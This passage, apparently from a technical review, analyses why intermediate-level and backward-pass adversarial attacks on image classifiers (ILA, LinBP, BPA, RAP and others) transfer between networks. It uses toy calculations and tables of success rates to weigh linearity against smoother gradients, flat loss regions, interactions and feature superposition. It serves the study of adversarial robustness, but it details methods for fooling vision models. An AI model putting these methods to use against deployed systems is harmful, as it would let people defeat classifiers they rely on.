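| Ordinary | W_kM_k … W_{d−1}M_{d−1}W_d ∇_f J | The masks and the output probabilities |
| LinBP | W_kW_{k+1} … W_d ∇_f J | The output probabilities |
| ILA | v | Nothing |
| Activation Attack | h(xₜ) − h(x + r) | The remaining distance to the target |

Suppose the upper part contains a unit that computes ReLU(z₁ − z₂) from two hidden values, and that the loss rises as fast as the unit's output. At z = (1, 2) the ReLU's input is −1, so the unit outputs 0. The ordinary gradient is (0, 0), because a small change to either hidden value has no effect. LinBP ignores the ReLU and gets (1, −1). If the baseline attack moved the hidden values by (0.5, −0.8), ILA uses that vector.

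The baseline's move raised the unit's input from −1 to 0.3 and switched it on. (In a full network, the baseline can find such a move through its effect on other units.) The ordinary gradient at the clean image doesn't show that this was possible, but the LinBP gradient and the guide both do, and their directions differ by only 13 degrees. In this case ILA behaves much like a linear attack.

However, this agreement depends on the guide. If the baseline had moved the hidden values by (0.5, 0.8), LinBP would still raise the unit's input, but ILA would lower it, even though ILA's objective would be just as linear as before. The two attacks also differ when the unit is on. At z = (3, 2), the ordinary gradient and the LinBP gradient are both (1, −1), but ILA still uses its guide.

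In one special case, removing the ReLUs from the backward pass is equivalent, on average, to removing the whole upper part. In the random two-layer network that Li and colleagues analysed in 2021, the average LinBP gradient is proportional to x − x*, where x is an image and x* is the best adversarial image. The same calculation applies if that network is the upper part and its input is a list of hidden values z. The average LinBP gradient is then proportional to z − z*, which is the gradient of ½‖z − z*‖². This is the Activation Attack's objective, with the identity in place of the upper part and z* as the target.

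This connection is an inference from Li and colleagues' formula, which they do not draw themselves, and it holds only for random weights. A trained upper part responds strongly to the hidden directions that separate the classes and weakly to others. The identity weights all directions equally, so any information about the classes has to come from the target image in the Activation Attack and from the guide in ILA.

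### Fitting a linear replacement to the loss

Attacks with regression-based guides replace the upper part most explicitly, because Li and colleagues fit a linear function to the loss and use it in place of the upper part as well as the softmax and the cross-entropy. In their 2022 extension of this method, Guo and colleagues gave two possible reasons for its success. One is that a more linear model probably yields more transferable images. The other is that a weighted sum of many baseline changes is a more damaging direction than a single change.

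The linear function's predictions hardly matter to the attack, which suggests that the attack's success does not come from the function being a good replacement for the upper part. In the main 2022 experiments, Guo and colleagues used ridge regression with λ = 10¹⁰. At a budget of 8/255, the average I-FGSM image moved the hidden values by a distance of about 1,921. Ten changes of that size have squared lengths that add up to about 3.7 × 10⁷, less than a hundredth of λ, so by this rough calculation the fitted function's predictions are less than 1% as large as the actual losses. The function is a very poor model of the upper part, but attacks that use it transfer well because each step depends on the direction of the weights and not on their size.

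On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that their combined guide moved the hidden values farther than ILA's guide did but raised the source model's own cross-entropy slightly less. Their guide transferred better despite being slightly worse at attacking the source, so the improvement cannot come from imitating the source's upper part more closely.

Guo and colleagues also ran a second version of their random pixel noise test, in which they added the noise directly to the hidden values. In both versions, the objective is exactly as linear in the hidden values as the one fitted to a real attack. The table gives average success over ten victim models, with a ResNet-50 source model and ridge regression.

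| Changes used to fit the weights | 16/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain I-FGSM) | 48.4% | 27.5% | 11.7% |
| I-FGSM images | 88.6% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Random noise in the pixels | 51.1% | 21.3% | 6.8% |
| Random noise in the hidden values | 35.0% | 12.3% | 4.2% |

With noise in the hidden values, the attack does worse than I-FGSM at every budget, so a linear objective is not enough. The attack fails largely because the hidden layer has about 200,000 values, while the fitted weights can only combine the ten directions that the noise happened to take. If the noise has no preferred direction, ten random directions capture on average about √(10/200,000), or 0.7%, of the length of any useful vector.

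These attacks were also weak on the source model, where hidden noise succeeded only 68.4% of the time at 8/255. The experiment therefore compares a good direction with a bad one, and does not show whether linearity also helps when the direction is good.

### What stays nonlinear

The objective in ILA is linear in the hidden values but not in the pixels, because the lower part keeps all its ReLUs. ILA's success is therefore limited evidence about the linearity hypothesis, which concerns the whole network. The lower part's nonlinearity can also affect whether an attack works. When Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet's lower part with a linear approximation, their attack could no longer bring one photograph's hidden values close to another's. ILA avoids this problem by recomputing ∂h/∂x at every step.

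Some nonlinearity makes no difference at all. ILA moves each pixel by the sign of the gradient, so multiplying u by a positive number changes nothing. An attacker who maximized

exp(v · (h(x + r) − h(x)))

would therefore take exactly the same steps as ILA, although the exponential is far from linear. What matters is whether a nonlinear stage changes the direction of u.

In a two-class network, the softmax and cross-entropy never change the direction of the loss gradient with respect to the logits. That gradient is (−q, q), where q is the probability of the wrong class, so only its length varies. With more classes, the direction can change. If three classes have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and the first is correct, the gradient is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02). If the attack changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, the gradient becomes (−0.90, 0.20, 0.70), about 37 degrees from its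 original direction.

Running ILA on the logits shows how much removing the upper layers matters, because at the logits there are none left to remove. In Huang and colleagues' 2018 experiments on ResNet-18, ILA at the logits transferred hardly better than plain I-FGSM and much worse than ILA at the third block. Most of ILA's advantage must therefore come from bypassing the upper layers, not from simplifying the loss. This test is only approximate because the 2018 attack used the flexible loss, which is not exactly linear.

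### A displacement is not a gradient

The linear reading treats ILA's guide as if it were the gradient of a simpler upper part of the network. But the guide is the direction in which the hidden values moved, which can be quite different from the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

At the toy network's "cat" image, (0.6, 0.4), the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden values is about (−0.20, 0.80), so raising the second value increases the loss more than lowering the first by the same amount. FGSM with a budget of 0.15 instead moves the hidden values by (−0.45, 0.10), mainly lowering the first. This displacement, which serves as the guide, is 63 degrees away from the gradient.

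The upper part of this network has no ReLUs, so LinBP and the ordinary attack send back the same vector, but ILA sends back a different one. ILA must therefore do more than make the upper part more linear.

The difference comes from the lower part. Write H for the matrix ∂h/∂x. A small gradient step of size α, taken without signs, changes the pixels by αHᵀu and the hidden values by about

v = αHHᵀu.

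The matrix HHᵀ enlarges the components of u that pixel changes can easily produce and shrinks the others. In the toy network, the second unit is off at the clean image, so a small step cannot change its output, no matter how much the loss depends on it.

ILA then sends this guide back through the lower part, which gives a pixel gradient of

Hᵀv = α(HᵀH)Hᵀu.

This is the ordinary pixel gradient multiplied by HᵀH, which gives more weight to pixel patterns that have a large effect on the hidden layer. By this calculation, ILA would differ from an ordinary attack even in a completely linear network. The approximation leaves out the sign steps and assumes that the lower part is nearly linear over a small step. None of these papers makes this argument, but it is consistent with the finding by Guo and colleagues that attacks transfer much less well when the score leaves out the size of the hidden-layer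 change.

A displacement and a gradient can also point in similar directions. In models that distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues found that the displacement between the two classes' average hidden values was strongly aligned with the last layer's weights. That displacement comes from averages over many images, whereas ILA's guide comes from one attack on one image, usually at a layer much farther from the output.

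### Why a middle layer works best

In the 2018 experiments on ResNet-18, ILA worked much better at the third block than at the first, even though a cut at the first block bypasses many more ReLUs. Removing nonlinearity therefore can't be all that matters, or the earliest cut would work best.

Huang and colleagues offered a more detailed account in 2019, a year before the LinBP paper. They described I-FGSM as an attempt to cross the source model's decision boundary, and ILA as an attempt to cross a flat approximation to it, a hyperplane perpendicular to the guide. In their account, three things change as the attacker moves the cut towards the output.

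Huang and colleagues defined the best transfer direction for an image as the perturbation within the budget that fools the most networks in a large collection. They estimated it with a perturbation made to fool all four of their CIFAR-10 networks at once. At each layer of the source network, they measured the angle between the hidden-layer changes produced by this perturbation and by I-FGSM. The angle was smaller in later layers, so I-FGSM's guide was closer to the estimated best direction there.

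When they used the perturbation that fools all four networks as ILA's guide, transfer improved substantially, mainly at the early layers where I-FGSM's guide was worst. This supports their account, but the improvement itself is unsurprising because they had access to the victim networks when they made the new guide.

A flat approximation of the source model's decision boundary becomes more accurate at later cuts because fewer nonlinear layers remain before the output, and at the last layer the boundary is exactly flat.

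**The source becomes too linear.** An attacker wants to cross the boundary that other networks share rather than the source's own. Huang and colleagues defined this "true" boundary as the boundary of a majority vote among many convolutional networks. They expected it to be flatter than the source's boundary at most layers, because averaging reduces the peculiarities of individual networks. At the last layer, however, the source's boundary is perfectly flat, so the shared boundary can't be flatter and is probably less flat. A flat approximation would then fit the source better than it fits the victims.

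On this account, transfer improves up to some middle layer because the guide gets better and the boundary gets flatter, then worsens because the source is too linear. The same reasoning is meant to justify the paper's rule of choosing the last layer whose disturbance curve peaks. If the flat boundary at a layer were nearly the same as the real one, I-FGSM would presumably have found the larger change already. A peak therefore suggests that the attack still has room to improve.

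### The test with added linear layers

To test the claim about excessive linearity, Huang and colleagues inserted three linear layers before the last layer of a ResNet-18, with and without an activation function after each new layer. With the activation functions, ILA's transfer fell less steeply towards the output, but ILA also did worse at earlier layers. They concluded that the extreme linearity of the last few layers is associated with poor results for ILA.

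More linearity goes with worse transfer here, but this doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, whose proposal is about making a nonlinear upper part of the network more linear. Without activation functions, the three new layers and the last layer multiply into a single matrix, so an attacker who cuts the network there bypasses no nonlinearity. The proposal therefore also predicts that ILA should keep its advantage for longer in the version with activation functions, where there is still nonlinearity to bypass. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ILA fails near the output because the source is too linear or because nothing is left to linearize.

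It can't isolate linearity completely either. Adding activation functions changes what a network learns, and Huang and colleagues tested only one architecture.

A compromise between the two accounts would explain why middle layers work better. The earlier the cut, the more nonlinearity it removes, but the less accurately a single direction can replace the layers above it. Guo and colleagues described a similar trade-off between linearity and accuracy when they removed ReLUs from a VGG-19, though they did not apply it to ILA.

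The pattern can also be explained without linearity. In 2018, Huang and colleagues suggested that the best layer to attack is the last one whose features other networks still share. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), which introduced a targeted attack on hidden layers, found that the best layers had well-separated, class-specific features that were not too strongly correlated with the source model's output. Either account could explain the drop near the output, where features may be specific to the source model.

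Huang and colleagues also thought that a simpler loss made ILA easier to optimize on the source. At the best layer for attacking the source, ResNet-18, ILA reduced its accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 3.3% for I-FGSM. ILA's larger steps are a simpler explanation for the difference, because I-FGSM with steps four times its usual size reduced the accuracy to 0.8% on a sample of 1,600 images.

### Using LinBP to make the guide

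If ILA and LinBP both work by making the upper part of the network more linear, combining them should add little. Guo and colleagues tested the combination on ImageNet by running LinBP first and using the resulting adversarial images as guides for ILA. The table gives the average success rate over five victim models, with a ResNet-50 source.

| Attack | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILA guided by I-FGSM | 93.2% | 67.8% | 41.0% |
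| LinBP | 96.9% | 75.5% | 46.2% |
| ILA guided by LinBP | 98.5% | 83.6% | 54.2% |
| ILA guided by LinBP with SGM | 98.7% | 84.7% | 57.6% |

At a budget of 0.05, adding ILA to LinBP raised success by 8 points. Extra steps are unlikely to explain this, because the baseline had already run for 300 steps, by which point I-FGSM had stopped improving. ILA therefore seems to do something that LinBP doesn't. The gain could still come from linearity, since ILA replaces the softmax and cross-entropy that LinBP keeps, but the results at the logits suggest that this replacement has little effect.

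Replacing I-FGSM's guide with LinBP's raised ILA's success by 16 points at the same budget. Both versions maximize a score that is equally linear in the hidden values, so the whole gain comes from the guide's direction. Linearity may have helped LinBP find that direction, but it can't explain why one ILA objective works better than another.

Guo and colleagues also compared ILA and LinBP at different cuts in a CIFAR-10 VGG-19 and an ImageNet ResNet-50, with three victim models per dataset. At suitable cuts, LinBP did about as well as ILA or better. This would make sense if ILA were a rougher form of linearization, since LinBP keeps the trained weights above the cut and ILA discards them. But two attacks can have similar success rates for different reasons, and both source models use ReLUs.

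ILA and LinBP behave very differently on networks without ReLUs. In the 2023 benchmark described earlier, ILA made attacks from a ViT-B source much stronger, while LinBP made them slightly weaker. Because both simplify the path through the upper part of the network, it is hard to attribute ILA's advantage with that source to a more linear backward pass.

Perturbation decay is another difficult case for the proposal, because it keeps all the ReLUs in the upper part and still beat the regression-based guides in its developers' ImageNet tests. An intermediate-level attack can evidently transfer well without removing the upper part's nonlinearity. Linearity may still play some role, since perturbation decay evaluates the upper part at a smaller hidden-layer change, over which the network may be closer to linear.

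### One-step attacks

Guo and colleagues also tested ILA with as few steps as possible, using one FGSM step to produce the guide and then one ILA step. The source models were a VGG-19 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives average success on the victim models.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 0.05 | CIFAR-10, 0.03 | ImageNet, 0.1 | ImageNet, 0.05 | ImageNet, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
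| FGSM | 55.1% | 35.6% | 56.0% | 36.1% | 26.2% |
| ILA guided by FGSM | 70.9% | 50.7% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 24.4% |
| LinBP, one step | 69.8% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 28.6% |

On CIFAR-10, ILA improved success by about 15 points. It did slightly better than LinBP but used one more step, and LinBP did better than ILA when given two steps (74.4% at a budget of 0.05). On ImageNet, ILA helped a little at the largest budget and was slightly worse than FGSM at the other two. It also reduced success on the ResNet-50 source from 86.5% to 74.6% at a budget of 0.05.

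ILA's objective is equally linear in the hidden values on both datasets, so its linearity can't determine whether a single step helps. But the poor ImageNet results don't show that linearity is useless, because single-step ILA computes ∂h/∂x only at the clean image and uses it for the whole perturbation budget. This requires the lower part of the network to be nearly linear too, an assumption that isn't part of the proposal.

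More steps might have made FGSM's guide useful. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Huang and colleagues, with a DenseNet-121 source and a budget of 0.015, FGSM alone left ResNet-18 with 65.0% accuracy. Ten ILA steps with an FGSM guide reduced this to 36.4%, compared with 45.1% after 20 steps of I-FGSM. A guide from one gradient step can be good enough if ILA runs for enough steps, at least on CIFAR-10.

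### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack is a stricter test of whether a single direction can replace the upper part of the network, because it has to reach one particular class, while an untargeted attack can succeed by moving an image far in almost any harmful direction. Guo and colleagues used targeted PGD as the baseline on CIFAR-10 and measured how often the victim models predicted the chosen label.

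| Source model | Budget | PGD | ILA | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 16/255 | 63.9% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| VGG-19 | 8/255 | 37.9% | 63.5% | 64.9% |
| VGG-19 | 4/255 | 11.6% | 22.8% | 23.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 60.8% | 46.7% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 35.9% | 39.3% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 13.4% | 15.9% | 19.7% |

In targeted attacks with the VGG-19 source, ILA was almost as good as LinBP. With the ResNet-18 source, it helped slightly at the two smaller budgets but lowered targeted success by 14 points at the largest. In untargeted attacks with the same source and largest budget, ILA raised success from 87.6% to 91.7%. The guide evidently still led to wrong labels, but less often to the target label.

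One possible reason is that ILA overshoots. Its score keeps rising as the hidden values move farther along the guide, but the region that the network assigns to the target class may lie only part of the way along. A larger budget would make the overshoot worse. Guo and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but their ImageNet results on the source models fit it. The table shows how often each source model gave the chosen label to images made on that model.

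| Source model | Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | ILA | 83.5% | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-50 | LinBP | 96.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Inception-v3 | PGD | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-v3 | ILA | 52.5% | 14.5% | 2.0% |
| Inception-v3 | LinBP | 4.0% | 6.1% | 4.3% |

A larger budget only adds to the images an attacker can choose from, so a good objective should not do worse with it. ILA does much worse on both source models, so its linear score poorly predicts how the upper part responds to a large hidden-layer change. The Activation Attack's quadratic penalty should prevent overshooting, because it makes the score highest at the target's hidden values, but Guo and colleagues did not include that attack in these tests.

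LinBP seems to fail at targeted attacks on Inception-v3 because ignoring the ReLUs gives the wrong direction from the start. Overshooting doesn't explain the failure, since LinBP's success is low at every budget. LinBP also uses the network's real probabilities, so its gradient shrinks as the target class becomes certain. Yet the same method makes untargeted attacks from Inception-v3 transfer much better.

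## Other explanations of why these attacks transfer

A more linear upper part of the network does not explain why ILA helps with transformer sources when LinBP does not, or why ILA transfers much better with some guides than with others. Researchers have proposed at least four other causes of transfer: smoother gradients, flat regions of the loss, weaker interactions between the parts of a perturbation, and similar arrangements of features in different networks. Most of the evidence for these causes comes from transfer attacks in general rather than from attacks on hidden layers specifically.

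### Smoother gradients

LinBP sets the ReLU's derivative to 1 everywhere, which makes it constant and removes its jump from 0 to 1 at zero. In a 2021 workshop paper, *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues tried to find out which of these changes matters. They suspected that the jump makes gradients near zero unstable, and that transfer improves because LinBP removes it.

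Their attack, ConBP, runs the network forward with its ReLUs but takes its gradients from softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU. For a ReLU with input z, it uses the derivative

1 / (1 + e^(−βz)),

which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. A large β makes the climb almost as abrupt as the ReLU's jump, and a β close to zero makes the derivative nearly constant.

The table shows how the two attacks' average success over six victim models varied as Zhang and colleagues changed more of the ReLUs in an ImageNet VGG-19, with β set to 0.5. Plain I-FGSM averaged 37.7%.

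| ReLU layers changed | LinBP | ConBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| 7 | 43.0% | 45.8% |
| 9 | 23.7% | 46.3% |
| 15 | 17.5% | 54.7% |

LinBP does better when it changes only a few ReLUs, but ConBP reaches a higher peak success rate and keeps improving where LinBP's success rate falls sharply. With a ResNet-50 source, a budget of 0.05 and the usual rescaling of residual blocks, ConBP averaged 82.4% and LinBP 73.4%. The gap was smaller when ILA followed each attack, with ConBP at 86.2% and LinBP at 83.8%. Almost all the individual success rates are whole percentages, so the test probably used 100 images, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

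Zhang and colleagues conclude that LinBP's success is not evidence for the linearity hypothesis. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because the derivative of softplus with β = 0.5 is nearly constant for small inputs. In the toy network, the "cat" image gives the two hidden units inputs of 0.8 and −0.2. Their ReLU derivatives are 1 and 0, but ConBP replaces these with 0.60 and 0.48, so it treats the units almost alike, as LinBP does.

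Smoothness isn't necessary for the improvement either. In the 2023 experiment described earlier, replacing a random half of the ReLU's zeros with ones helped as much as replacing all of them, although the derivative still jumped between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also developed the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA). It replaces the ReLU's derivative with that of another smooth function, SiLU:

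s(z) · (1 + z · (1 − s(z))), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is 0.5 at zero and approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. In the toy network it is 0.86 and 0.40 for the two units, so the pixel gradient becomes about (−0.67, 0.49), which lies between the ordinary gradient of (−0.40, 0.20) and LinBP's (−1.20, 1.00).

BPA also changes max-pooling, which normally sends the whole gradient back to the largest value in each small window. BPA divides the gradient among all the values in the window with a softmax:

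share of value zᵢ = e^(t·zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t·zⱼ).

If a window holds the values 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and t is 10, the largest value gets 73% of the gradient, the second largest gets 27% and the others get almost nothing. Wang and colleagues used t = 10 for ResNet-50, which has a single max-pooling layer near the input. They tested the two changes separately, with ten attack steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the average success rate over nine victim models.

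| Backward pass | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6% | 26.9% |
| LinBP | 29.3% | 35.8% |
| BPA, ReLUs only | 31.0% | 40.1% |
| BPA, max-pooling only | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| BPA, both | 37.1% | 47.0% |

With MI-FGSM, BPA beats LinBP by about 11 points, but only about 4 of those points come from the smoother ReLU derivative. The rest come from max-pooling, which is in a part of the network that LinBP doesn't change and that ILA keeps when it drops the upper layers.

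The max-pooling results also fit the linearity hypothesis poorly. Setting every max-pooling derivative to 1 makes that step of the backward pass linear, but it lowered MI-FGSM's average success rate slightly, from 26.7% to 26.0%. Setting only a random 30% of the zero derivatives to 1 raised it to 30.8%. When Wang and colleagues varied t in the full attack, they got the worst results at t = 0, which splits the gradient evenly and is also linear.

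Smoother gradients also help ILA, which averaged 30.5% in the same tests with the ordinary backward pass, 38.1% with LinBP and 47.3% with BPA. ILA's lead over MI-FGSM shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.3 when both use BPA, which is expected if part of ILA's advantage comes from avoiding blocked gradients in the upper layers. ILA might still add more to BPA in a longer attack, since it added 8 points when run after 300 steps of LinBP.

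In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BPA averages 66.5% and LinBP 46.6%, or 64.0% and 42.1% when the source model is excluded. BPA leads by 20 points on convolutional victims and by 27 on transformers, so its advantage extends to networks built differently from the source.

Smoothing does not always help this much. Another attack in the benchmark, IAA, replaces ReLUs with softplus and scales down the residual branches, using an automatic search to choose both settings. It averages 48.1%, or 43.7% without the source. The benchmark's description of IAA includes no change to max-pooling, which may explain part of the gap.

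### Flat regions of the loss

Two networks trained for the same task probably have similar loss surfaces that do not line up exactly, so an image on a narrow peak of the source's loss may miss the corresponding peak of the victim's. Suppose one adversarial image has a source loss of 5 that drops to 1 after a small shift in its pixels, while another has a source loss of 4 that drops only to 3.5 after the same shift. If the victim's loss surface is the source's surface moved by that shift, the victim's loss is 1 on the first image and 3.5 on the second, so the second image is more harmful to the victim despite its lower source loss.

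An attack called RAP, short for reverse adversarial perturbation, searches for images of the second kind. It solves

maximize over r the minimum over s of J(x + r + s, y), subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε and ‖s‖∞ ≤ ρ.

For each candidate image x + r, the attack finds the small shift s that lowers the loss most. It then adjusts r so that the loss stays high even after that shift. MEF, one of the strongest attacks in the benchmark, also optimizes against the nearby point where the loss is lowest. GNP and PGN look for images where the gradient of the loss is small.

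The table gives average success in the benchmark, recalculated without the ResNet-50 source. It includes GRA, which averages gradients from several points near the image and penalizes gradient signs that keep flipping.

| Attack | 3 convolutional victims | 4 transformers | 5 defences | All 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| GNP | 59.5% | 30.1% | 33.6% | 38.9% |
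| RAP | 78.9% | 43.1% | 37.6% | 49.8% |
| GRA | 83.3% | 63.0% | 56.6% | 65.4% |
| PGN | 86.8% | 67.3% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 75.7% |

All the attacks that seek flat regions beat MI-FGSM, and MEF also beats every hidden-layer attack in the benchmark. But these attacks use gradients from several nearby points, which could improve transfer by cancelling out peculiarities of the source model. GRA does nearly as well as PGN without an explicit flatness objective. Averaging over nearby points may itself lead an attack towards flat regions, so separating the two effects would require measuring how flat the loss is around each attack's images, as well as its success rate.

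A flatness objective evidently does not guarantee better transfer. CWA attacks four convolutional networks at once, looking for images where the networks' losses are flat and the peaks of those losses are close together. On the nine models not used to make the images, its average success rate is 43.2%, compared with 52.2% for simply attacking the four networks together. This does not refute the idea that flatness helps transfer, because CWA changes more than flatness.

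Flatness and local linearity are easy to confuse because both involve low curvature, but a loss that rises steeply in a straight line is linear without being flat. The linearity hypothesis is about the path from the clean image, along which a constant slope lets small pixel changes add up, while flatness is about the area around the finished adversarial image, where a steep slope is a disadvantage.

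Searching for flat regions would not help in an exactly linear network. With two classes, the worst shift s lowers the wrong class's lead by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same amount for every image. RAP would therefore choose the same image as an ordinary attack, apart from effects at the limits of the pixel range. If searching for flat regions improves transfer, it must do so because real networks are not linear.

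Perturbation decay, the hidden-layer attack that keeps the upper part's ReLUs, looks for a hidden-layer change that would still be harmful at a fraction of its size. Like this approach, it therefore favours images whose effect doesn't depend on reaching one exact point.

### Weaker interactions between parts of a perturbation

Changing two pixels together can raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The excess is their interaction. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* defines it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. If v(S) is the rise in the loss when only the pixels in S change, the interaction of pixels a and b is the average of

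v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S)

over different sets S of other pixels.

The toy network has only two pixels, so S is empty. Lowering the first pixel of the "cat" image by 0.15 raises the loss by 0.063, and lowering the second by 0.15 raises it by 0.031. Making both changes raises it by 0.193, so the interaction is about 0.099, roughly half the total. The interaction is this large because only the two changes together switch on the second hidden unit.

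The 2022 paper argues that perturbations with strong interactions transfer poorly, and that twelve known methods improve transfer because they weaken interactions. Much of the argument rests on one formula. If the loss is approximately quadratic around the clean image, the interactions of all pairs of pixels, including each pixel's interaction with itself, add up to

rᵀHr,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This measures how much the loss curves in the direction of the perturbation r. It is zero if the loss is exactly linear, which connects this account to the linear one. The reverse does not hold, because a perturbation can have weak interactions on a highly curved loss if it avoids the curved directions.

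Three of the twelve methods attack hidden layers:

- For ILA, the paper proves that the interactions are no stronger than those of an ordinary many-step attack with the same L2 norm.
- For FIA, it argues that masking pixels mostly destroys interactions that depend on many other pixels, and that these make up most of the total.
- For a targeted attack based on feature distributions, it argues informally that the small network the attack places above the hidden layer is more linear than the layers it replaces, and so has less curvature.

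The twelve include LinBP and RAP but not the Activation Attack, which the paper lists among earlier methods. The proof for LinBP covers only two classes.

The proofs rely on strong simplifications. They ignore the sign and clipping steps, drop all terms of the loss beyond the second order, and treat many-step attacks as infinitely many tiny steps. They also assume that the perturbation does not significantly change which ReLUs are active. Sabour and colleagues' counts of active units show that this last assumption is far from true in CaffeNet's last hidden layer.

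Assuming that the ReLUs are fixed removes the nonlinearity that LinBP and ILA bypass. The logits are then linear in the pixels, so all the curvature of the loss comes from the softmax and the cross-entropy. If the toy network's second unit had to stay off, the interaction between the pixels would fall from 0.099 to about 0.003.

The two-class case exposes a further weakness. With fixed ReLUs, the sum of interactions is

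q(1 − q)(g · r)²,

where q is the probability of the wrong class and g is the gradient of the gap between the two logits. An ordinary attack without sign steps moves along g, so it has the strongest interactions of any perturbation of its length. LinBP therefore cannot have stronger ones, but neither can random noise of the same length, which hardly transfers at all. Weak interactions can be useful only in a perturbation that also does harm.

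The argument that weaker interactions improve transfer rests partly on runner-up classes. Suppose the source gives "dog" the second-highest score for a photograph of a cat. An attack will push the image towards "dog", which may fail on a victim whose second choice is "horse". If the source spreads its remaining probability more evenly, the attack mostly weakens "cat", which should work on both. The paper proves, under further assumptions, that more even predictions go with weaker interactions in a one-step attack. The link between more even predictions and better transfer is an assumption about how networks differ.

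Experiments also support this explanation. On 50 ImageNet photographs and four networks, perturbations of equal L2 norm were less effective against other networks when their interactions were stronger. The paper also introduces an attack that subtracts the average interaction, computed over a 16 × 16 grid of image regions, from the usual loss. With a ResNet-34 source, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 100 steps, this penalty raised PGD's average success rate over seven victim networks from 41.9% to 69.6%, while MI-FGSM reached 57.2%. Adding the same penalty to the skip gradient method helped less, raising its average from 73.6% to 78.1%.

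The 2026 benchmark did not find a similar benefit. The interaction penalty averages about 33% on its twelve victims, about the same as MI-FGSM. The benchmark uses only ten steps and normally builds such attacks on MI-FGSM, which, according to the 2022 paper, already weakens interactions. Either difference could hide a gain, but the penalty is at best much less useful under those conditions.

### Similar arrangements of features

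The fourth explanation concerns what the networks have learned. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, treat a feature as a meaningful property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, that a network represents as a direction in a hidden layer. The hidden values are then approximately a sum,

h(x) ≈ a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + … + a_M(x)v_M,

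where vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ(x) is how strongly the feature is present.

A layer with d values can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the network stores more than d features by letting their directions overlap. The features then interfere, so increasing one also changes the values the network computes for others.

Suppose a network must pick which of four classes has the most evidence, but has only two hidden values. It could store the classes along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so that evidence for the third class counts against the first and evidence for the fourth counts against the second. If the evidence is (1, 0.55, 0, 0.2), the first two logits are 1 and 0.35, and the network picks the first class. An attacker who can change each of these evidence values by up to 0.2 can produce (0.8, 0.75, 0.2, 0). The first class still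 has the most evidence, but the logits are now 0.6 and 0.75, so the network picks the second. With four hidden values, the network could store the classes at right angles to each other, so each logit would equal the evidence for its class and the attack would fail.

Stevinson and colleagues give a formula for the best attack on such a network. If h = Ex and each class c has a weight vector w_c, the perturbation of limited L2 norm that most increases the lead of class k over class j is proportional to

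Eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

In the example, this gives (−1, 1, 1, −1) for an attack from the first class to the second. The attacker changes the evidence for all four classes, although only two of them are competing.

They tested the formula on small networks that had to find the class with the largest total evidence. Because the correct class can be computed from the input, they could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the true class. PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's. This is as expected, since the networks are linear and the formula is the gradient of the gap between two logits. The more informative result is that 1,000 attacks all failed when the network had as many hidden values as classes. That network was also linear, so linearity alone did not make the others vulnerable.

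The formula also shows when an attack should transfer. If a second network has the same directions and class weights, all turned by the same rotation Q, its best perturbation is

(QE)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = Eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

because QᵀQ is the identity. The matrices cancel much as they do in the proof by Gupta and colleagues. The open question is whether separately trained networks end up this similar.

In the small networks, that depended on the training data. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together, and for each condition they compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different random seeds.

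| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement of features across seeds | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | Varies widely | 5% |
| Linked in pairs of classes | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Linked in a cycle of all classes | Almost the same, apart from rotation | 98% |

Classes that often occur together get directions that interfere less, so stronger links between classes leave fewer possible arrangements of the directions. Transfer rises as the arrangements become more alike. The formula predicts this trend, although the training data also differ between the conditions, not just the arrangements.

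The main networks in these tests are all linear, so their linearity cannot explain why transfer ranges from 5% to 98%. The second premise of the linearity hypothesis is that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. In these tests, that premise holds when the data allow only one good arrangement of features and fails when they allow many. Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as a refinement of the linearity hypothesis, in which linearity makes gradient attacks possible and the arrangement of features determines which directions are vulnerable.

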